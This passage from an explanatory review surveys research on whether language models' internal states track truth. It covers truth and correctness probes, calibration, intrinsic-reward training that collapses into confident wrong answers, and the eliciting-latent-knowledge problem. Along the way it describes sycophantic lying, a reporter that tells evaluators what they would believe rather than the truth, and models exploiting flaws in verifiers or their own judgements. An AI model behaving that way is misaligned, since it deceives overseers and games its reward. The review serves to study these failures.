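Probes can also fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, though one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three, although a calculator can check both kinds. One likely reason for the low scores on equations is that the model has to compute the result while reading the equation, and a probe can't find a result the model hasn't computed.

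How well a probe works also depends on where the false statement appears. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025), probes worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when small talk followed it. Ending each conversation with a fixed request to look for lies helped considerably. Even an irrelevant request to count letters helped somewhat, so part of the problem was the change in format.

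### Probes for the model's own answers

To assess a model's answers, researchers can have the model answer many questions, check and label each answer as right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the labels. The probe's score then estimates the probability that an answer is correct, which researchers can compare with the model's stated confidence.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from a set of articles. The model was overconfident: it was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The researchers' preferred probe combined activations from across the model's reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The AUROC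 was almost the same, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

The probe thus improved calibration but not discrimination. Replacing every "93%" with "70%" and every "75%" with "44%" could produce the same kind of improvement without a probe. AUROC doesn't change as long as the replacements keep the forecasts in the same order. Neither method would help a reviewer choose which forecasts to check first.

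In other tests, probes improved both measures. The table adds results for two larger models from Sarfati and colleagues' study, and results on factual questions from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Xi and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA and also tested it on other datasets.

| Model and questions | ECE: stated | ECE: probe | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe |
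|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |

When the researchers remove forecasts whose reasoning had already revealed the answer, the gain in AUROC for GLM-4.7-Flash could be due to chance. The gain for GLM-4.5-Air remains under the same kind of control.

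A probe can also have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA Verified, Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.661 for stated confidence. But Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time, so a probe that scored every answer zero would have had an ECE of 0.066.

Adjusting a model's stated confidence is sometimes enough to match a probe's calibration. Sarfati and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B, already trained for calibration, on competition math. After adjustment, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative. Xi and colleagues caution that such adjustments rarely carry over to new material.

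### Which questions, or which answers?

A probe might only recognize which questions are hard, much as the invented ratings in the last section were based on fame. To test for this, Xi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and looked only at questions with both right and wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model, no better than agreement among the samples. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

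In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, which is less overconfident, but a user with any acceptance threshold below 66% would still have accepted the answer.

The forecasting probes seem to work similarly. They reached an AUROC of about 0.76 even when they used only activations from before the model began to reason. They may partly detect whether the articles contained the answer, since the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% when they did not. But the model may also have largely settled on an answer by then. A larger model from the same family still gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions without reasoning.

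Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimates as its own confidence, so users would not need access to the activations. On question sets outside the training data, the fine-tuning lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113.

### Truth in different settings

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested how well truth directions generalize. Probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement, which were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behavior. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but the same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on two kinds of lying.

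The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. This label concerns honesty rather than truth, because the model's first answer could have been wrong and the user's right.

The second, "expectation-inverted" lying, used a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then met the user's expectations, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked the researchers' definition of honesty would have an AUROC of 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. Probes trained on this set and tested on the five ordinary types scored about 0.28,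 so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. Some reversal is unsurprising because their training labels were reversed.

A single probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together performed about as well on each type as the best probe trained on a single type. So the activations do contain a general direction, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it. The researchers had to include labelled examples of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and they warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

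Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialized truth directions. After removing the general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that worked on one type of truth but were close to chance on the others. Post-training seems to affect how these directions are organized. Probes trained on the ordinary types of truth other than ethics detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

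The study also shows that ordinary cosine similarity can be a misleading way to compare two probes. It explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while a version that gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%. This is another reason not to conclude too much from the nearly perpendicular directions that Miao and Ungar found for accuracy and stated confidence.

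### Recalling an answer and getting it right

The studies so far leave open what a correctness probe detects when it works. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that it mostly detects whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model with no information about an obscure person has to guess a birthplace. But a model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions the two together. That error comes from the same process as a correct answer. (The paper's example of a correct answer from this association is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is also false. Obama worked and taught there.)

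To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of thousands of people. They then blocked each model from drawing on the person's name at later tokens and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. They classed a wrong answer as an "associated" error, here called a recall error, if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 recall errors and 7,381 other errors.

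They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Recall errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
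| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All the signals, including page views, which don't involve the model, detected the other errors well, but none reliably detected recall errors. The best probe's 0.69 is close to the 0.65 that Xi and colleagues measured within questions. The two tests are quite different, but in both, the probe could no longer rely mainly on whether the model had relevant information.

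If a filter removed all the other errors and kept every correct answer, 1,406 of the remaining 4,912 answers (29%) would still be recall errors. Recall errors are also more common for well-known people. They made up 14% of answers in the most popular of three groups and 1% in the least popular. A user who trusts the model more on familiar subjects would therefore see more of these errors.

Fine-tuning the model to decline questions also did little to separate recall errors from correct answers. After training on 1,000 of the other errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to recall errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on recall errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

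The method of sorting the errors exaggerates the overlap somewhat. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as a recall error only if it depended on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so a probe based on attention to the name was bound to have difficulty separating the two. They partly address this by disrupting other activations, which affected recall errors and correct answers similarly. The evidence comes from four kinds of question and two fairly small models that answered without reasoning first. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth beyond recall.

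This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's results. They picked statements whose truth the models very likely represented correctly, so a probe for what the model represented would have scored nearly the same as a probe for truth. Cheang and colleagues studied errors that the model had produced by recall, where the two probes' scores can differ.

### The labels decide what a probe measures

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into multistep arithmetic problems. Probes they trained on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong final answer. Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model has encoded and what it does. But the labels recorded whether someone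 had inserted an error, and a model can recover from one, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on those labels to predict the final answer.

A truth probe depends on its labels in the same way. It measures a property of the activations that matched those labels during training, and several properties may match them equally well. If every true statement in the training set is widely believed and every false one is not, the labels for truth and for popular belief are identical. A test set with the same pattern can't show which of the two the probe has learned. The labels differ only on statements such as common misconceptions, and labeling those correctly requires someone to check them without relying on the model.

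## Can confidence replace a verifier as the reward in training?

Developers train a truth probe on answers that someone has checked. They can also train a language model with no checker at all, by rewarding it for answers it is already confident in.

### Rewards with and without an answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker scores the model's answers during training. A common method, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each problem, each response receives a reward, and the method turns the rewards into "advantages":

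advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Three responses give the correct answer, 12, and five give 15. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight responses earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the problem would have no effect on training.

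An intrinsic reward needs no answer key, because it comes from the model's own confidence or agreement. The simplest is majority voting:

reward = 1 if the response gives the group's most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In the example, each of the five wrong responses now has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three right ones has −1.29, so the update is the exact opposite of the correct one.

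Self-certainty works at the level of tokens. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal:

self-certainty = average over the response's tokens of [−log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v)]

Here V is the number of possible tokens and p(v) is the probability of token v. With four possible tokens, the value in brackets is 0 if the probabilities are all 25%, 0.43 if they are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 2.08 if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. A related method rewards low entropy. Entropy is −Σ p(v) log p(v), which falls from 1.39 to 0.94 to 0.17 in the same three cases. None of these formulas includes the correct answer.

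### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a model's answers to a single problem. They start from a standard training objective:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this change. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

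Under majority voting, this multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two groups, so the odds of the majority answer also grow by a factor of e^(1/β). If the majority answer's share is p, then

new share = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and a starting share of 40%, the majority answer's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying them by e (about 2.72) gives 1.81, a share of 64%. If the updated model becomes the reference for the next step, the share rises to 83% and then 93%. The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 20%, the right answer's share drops to about 2% after the three steps.

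If the penalty always referred back to the original model instead of taking a new reference at each step, the best share would stay at 64% however long training lasted. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. A penalty that small could hardly have helped, because at that β the formula multiplies the odds by e^200.

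Each step of real training moves only part of the way to that step's optimum. The theorem is that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes, which is more likely when the model samples many responses, and if each update closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the current share and that step's optimum. The main text assumes only that the share keeps rising, which is too weak because the increases could shrink and leave the share stuck below 100%. The proof uses the stronger assumption. If every step reaches its optimum, the combined share of all other answers eventually shrinks at each step to about e^(−1/β) times its previous value, or 0.37 times for β = 1.

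He and colleagues tested this on four math problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 responses per step. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The theorem covers only majority voting. Most of the other intrinsic rewards have a proof sketch, and self-certainty needs a separate argument.

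Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding any information. Suppose that on each of ten problems, a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time. That answer is right on seven of the problems, and on the other three the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. A single response is then right 34% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, the model always gives what was its most common answer, so it is right 70% of the time.

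On this account, a model can't do better or worse than its original majority votes, so sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes falls almost to zero.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with true labels and once with majority votes. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version at first matched or beat the true-label version. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

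The researchers tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem for five intrinsic rewards, including majority voting. Nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable choices, the collapse still happened after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Sampling more responses per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer.

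The rewards also failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response taught the model to write very little, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, since a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly.

Results for programming are similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, using either test cases or one of four confidence measures as the reward. On new problems, the model trained with test cases solved 15.4% at step 100. The best confidence reward, low token entropy, peaked slightly higher, at 16.6% at step 30, but the model did not sustain that level. With self-certainty as the reward, the share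 solved had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

Under all four confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 when test cases provided the reward. Models that trained on self-certainty as a warm-up before switching to test cases did not do significantly better than models that used test cases from the start.

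To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the Qwen model separately on each of 25 math problems, rewarding responses to which it gave a high average log-probability. They then checked the answer it gave when always choosing the most likely token. Training changed that answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was right.

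The paper also suggests using the timing of the collapse to choose which models to train. Across seven models, those that collapsed later when trained on majority-vote rewards gained more from training on true labels, and finding the collapse took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training. The test does require true labels, because collapse is defined as the step at which majority-vote rewards match the true rewards for less than 1% of responses. The paper nevertheless states that the test needs none.

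Deciding when to stop training poses the same difficulty. The reward rises both before and after accuracy peaks, so it can't be used to find the peak. Shrinking responses or identical answers to different problems would be warning signs, but accuracy might decline slowly without either. Someone has to check answers to find the best stopping point.

### Why wrong answers can still help

Small training sets can avoid collapse. He and colleagues found that performance remained stable over 600 steps of training on 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to collapse. This makes intrinsic rewards more promising for test-time training, in which a model trains without labels on the same questions it has to answer. Training on 40 competition problems improved the Qwen model's accuracy on those problems and on a different competition.

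The right answers did not even have to be in the majority. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems but improved on two competitions it had not trained on. In a smaller test, they trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. (These were favorable cases, since they were also the two that had become correct when the model trained on them directly.)

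Some gains are larger than sharpening should allow. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, a majority vote over 1,024 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After majority-vote training on those problems, a single response was right 68.1% of the time. Training on one problem must have helped with others, an effect not covered by a theorem that considers each problem separately.

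*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how that could happen. Each training step combines the updates from a batch of problems, and all of them change the same weights. In Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many others push the model in the same direction.

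Random errors show why. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The first ε is the same for every response, so it disappears when the method subtracts the group's average. If the method doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update has the same direction as the correct one and is 40% as large.

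Experiments confirmed this for random flips of up to 30% of rewards. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones changed the update's direction.

Majority-vote errors resembled random ones. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimated cosine similarity between the expected majority-vote update and the expected true-label update was between 0.997 and 1.013. (A cosine can't exceed 1, so the excess is sampling error.) In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

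This is the strongest evidence for intrinsic rewards, but it leaves out some of the hardest cases. The comparison excludes problems on which every response earned the same true reward, because true labels then produce no update to compare with. This removed 92 of the 256 problems in one batch, including any that the model never solved. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer on those unsolved problems.

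The match also holds only for individual steps, and the model trained on true labels still performed better in the end. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions. Repeated sampling doesn't reveal shared errors, as DeepSeek's consistent mistakes on trivia showed.

### Collapse as a contest between problems

Training on 128 problems is safe but training on 512 is not, which is odd because more training data usually helps. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on how problems affect each other.

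In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−". The model's leaning on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where a positive value favors "+". The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a real language model, v might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, but every problem pushes on the shared bias v. At first, half the problems lean each way and their pushes on v cancel out. Chance then creates a slight imbalance, which grows while most problems are undecided and shrinks once they have settled. With three responses per vote, a problem counts as undecided while the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time. When there are more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow. If it grows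 enough, every problem ends up with the same answer.

The critical number of problems is approximately

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1, where the model initially gave its preferred answers 62% of the time, the critical number was about 536. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance.

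Ding then trained a small neural network to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and collapse returned when the direction was restored. But measurements taken before training underestimated the risk of collapse. In one setting where they indicated almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

A bonus for giving both answers equally often did not preserve accuracy either. The network stopped giving the same answer for every input, but its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so this explanation of the collapse in Qwen is plausible but not established.

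Ding's collapse is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that majority-vote errors hardly share a direction. They measured this at the start of training and at later points such as steps 10 and 20, while the collapse starts from an imbalance too small to notice and takes time to build up.

If a bias toward certain answers drives the collapse, it might help to stop training the answers directly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote to reward a response but excludes the answer tokens from the update, so that training acts on the reasoning. It also refines the reward by comparing pairs of responses. On three models, this method matched training with true labels and remained stable. That is evidence that collapse isn't inevitable, though not conclusive, because the most stable runs by He and colleagues also looked healthy for hundreds of steps.

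### Buying labels for some of the problems

A developer with a limited number of true labels has to decide which problems to use them on. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong votes caused majority-vote training to collapse. Training became stable when they used an answer key to remove the problems with wrong votes. Before the collapse, the votes became less and less accurate. The sharpening theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that majority answers never change.

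They then trained models on 17,398 math problems with true labels for 20% of the problems in each batch. That is about 3,480 labels per pass, so the total over the two training passes could be as high as 6,960. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems. In the three rows where true labels went to random, high-entropy or low-probability problems, the other 80% used majority votes instead.

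| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, for the most varied answers (high entropy) | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true labels, for the least probable responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
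| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling low-confidence examples worked about as well as labeling random ones, and neither worked much better than having no labels. Confidence may still help a reviewer decide what to check first, because a reviewer is looking for wrong answers, while a label is most useful in training where the vote would do the most harm.

Wang and colleagues measure that harm as the distance between the advantages computed from the true label and those computed from the vote. In the earlier example, with five votes for 15 and three for the correct 12, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, and the distance is 5.7, the largest possible for eight responses. If the other three responses had also been wrong, the true advantages would all have been zero and the distance would have been 2.8. True labels are therefore most valuable for problems where the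 correct answer narrowly lost the vote.

Nobody can calculate this distance before getting the label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier uses the model's activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses to estimate whether a vote is right. A second estimates how many of the minority answers are right. Both learn from the labels collected so far, much as a correctness probe does.

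CARE then accepts the most reliable votes among the model's own answers in place of true labels, obtains true labels for the problems where they should help most, and drops the rest. For the two larger models, it accepted votes on 25% of the problems, obtained labels for 20% and dropped the other 55%. For the smallest, it accepted votes on only 10%.

Dropping the doubtful problems was important. When the researchers used the real distances to choose the labels but kept all the remaining votes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 35.0%, below CARE's 37.1%. CARE came within about one percentage point of full labelling on the smallest and largest models but was four points behind on the middle one. On the smallest model, it matched full labelling once it had labels for 40% of the problems.

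### Rewards from proof checkers and programs

A proof checker or test suite applies the same standard throughout training, even as the model improves or its preferences shift. Finding a proof may take a mathematician years, but Lean can check it reliably in seconds. He et al. cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of math problems that software had translated into formal statements. Such a model has to produce a proof that the checker accepts to raise its reward, and becoming more certain isn't enough.

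A model might also learn to exploit flaws in a verifier, such as gaps in a test suite or a mistake in a formal statement. But a developer can add tests or correct the statement, and the improved verifier will then reject answers that the old one accepted, however confident the model is in them.

One experiment lies between the two kinds of reward. He and colleagues had a model solve Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions against a list of rules and trained on those judgements. The researchers class this as an external reward because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But the reward depends on the model's own judgement, so it is closer to P(True) than to external verification.

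Rewarding solutions that the model itself judged correct worked much better than rewarding confident responses. Its judgements became less accurate at around step 200, when it began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, but they partly recovered and the solutions kept improving. An instruction-tuned model went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, although both asked for essentially the same checks, whereas a short checking program would have given the same verdict with either wording.

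## Do signals tested on checkable questions hold where nobody can check?

A short program can check a Countdown solution, but no program can check whether a research plan is sound, and people often can't either. Developers could train and test a confidence signal on questions with known answers, then rely on it for questions nobody can check. That works only if a given level of confidence indicates the same chance of being correct on both kinds of question, and scores on questions with known answers can't prove that it does.

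### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible plan of action. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people, but some of those plans might tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, so it must contain the information that something is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information honestly.

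The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" in simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the model's own account of events into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

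| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer that viewers would mark as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, and the tape is visible | no | no | no | no |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless recording | no | no | yes | yes |

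The first three situations can serve as training data, but both reporters score perfectly on them, so more examples of the same kinds would not distinguish the two. The fourth situation would, but viewers who graded it would mark the direct translator wrong. Mistakes in the training labels can also count against the direct translator. If viewers mislabel one example in 100 in a way the human simulator can predict, the simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99%, so training favors the simulator.

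The same problem affects confidence. Suppose the direct translator outputs the probability that its answer is true, and the human simulator outputs the probability that viewers will mark its answer as right. As long as the viewers make no mistakes, the two probabilities are the same, and so are the reporters' ECE and AUROC. With the flawless recording, the human simulator could output 99% for a false answer. A Brier-type reward doesn't prevent this, because it trains a model to predict the checker's verdict.

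Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, the reporter that answers honestly, because the prediction model already has to infer what is happening. But they see no guarantee of this, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into a theorem. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as the diamond's location, the camera picture, the model's answer and the evaluator's verdict. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, and the training reward can't depend directly on a latent variable. The theorem relies on these definitions:

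- A distribution is a version of the world, such as one with clumsy thieves or one with expert thieves. Training covers only some distributions.
- An agent is a complete rule for how to answer in every distribution.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest possible average reward in each of them.
- An agent is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable.
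- An evaluation simulator gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe.

The argument has five steps:

1. During training, the evaluator is always right. For every training question, the most probable answer is therefore also the one the evaluator most probably believes.
2. The goals "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator believes" thus have the same best answers throughout training.
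3. In some distribution outside training, the evaluator makes a predictable mistake, and there the two goals have different best answers.
4. Consider an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere. It earns the maximum reward in training, but gives an answer it considers false where the evaluator is wrong.
5. If a training strategy may produce any agent that earns the maximum reward in training, it may produce this one.

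By a companion theorem, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. The agent then earns more reward by matching the evaluator than by giving its best guess.

The premise of step 5 limits what the main theorem proves. According to the abstract, no training strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem covers only strategies that are "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. A strategy can depend only on behavior and still favor some agents over others. The theorem concerns what developers can guarantee, not how often training goes wrong, so it would still hold if 99 of 100 training runs produced honest agents, as long as the developers could not rule out a dishonest one.

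Whether training tends to produce honest reporting or simulation of an evaluator is an empirical question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simple functions first, which would help if honest reporting is the simpler of the two. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes but copied others, so a preference for simplicity did not reliably lead to the truth.

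Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A real model might have no single concept for "the diamond is in the vault", only information about what is at each point in space. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, so the result doesn't depend on a mismatch between their concepts and the model's. The theorem covers answers that name a single value, not stated probabilities, but the vault example shows that much the same argument applies to confidence.

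The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect activations, because it defines an agent only by its behavior. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people think, so its activations should be especially useful for that prediction. But an honest reporter also needs to represent human concepts to answer in terms people understand.

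A truth probe can have the same problem, because a direction that represents "the evaluator would accept this" can fit the probe's training labels as well as one that represents "this is true".

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues also show when feedback gives an agent reason to be honest. For example, a football referee might decide whether players are offside using assistants' reports that are right 99% of the time. If the referee is later rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms, the referee does best by following the reports. The referee's calls are then honest, including the 1% that are wrong. More generally, when feedback rewards true answers, an agent does best by giving its best guess, even if it doesn't know the truth.

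(An appendix to the paper cites a proof that no scoring rule can reward people for naming the value they consider most probable. That proof concerns continuous quantities, such as an exact temperature. When there is a list of separate options, a reward of 1 for the right one does exactly this.)

Random mistakes by the evaluator don't necessarily remove the incentive. Like the randomly flipped rewards in the last section, they shrink the differences in average reward, but the most probable answer still earns the most as long as fewer than half the verdicts are reversed. If the mistakes are predictable, however, an agent can earn more by learning them.

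If an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer to a question, its answer is honest exactly when it is true. As the agent becomes more capable, its model of the world becomes more accurate, and once it assigns the true answer a probability above one half, its best guess is right. Friedl and colleagues prove this for almost all environments in which the best response varies between distributions and the agent's answers can affect its reward directly but don't affect anything else that determines it.

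These results explain why checking answers correctly during training helps. But we can't use them to tell an honest agent from an evaluation simulator, because both give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on easy questions with reliable labels and using it on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues start from this approach, and some experiments support it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models fine-tuned on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers, could generalize from easy to hard problems even when models that write answers did not.

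Kordi and colleagues ran a finer test. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six question sets and estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The researchers divided each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

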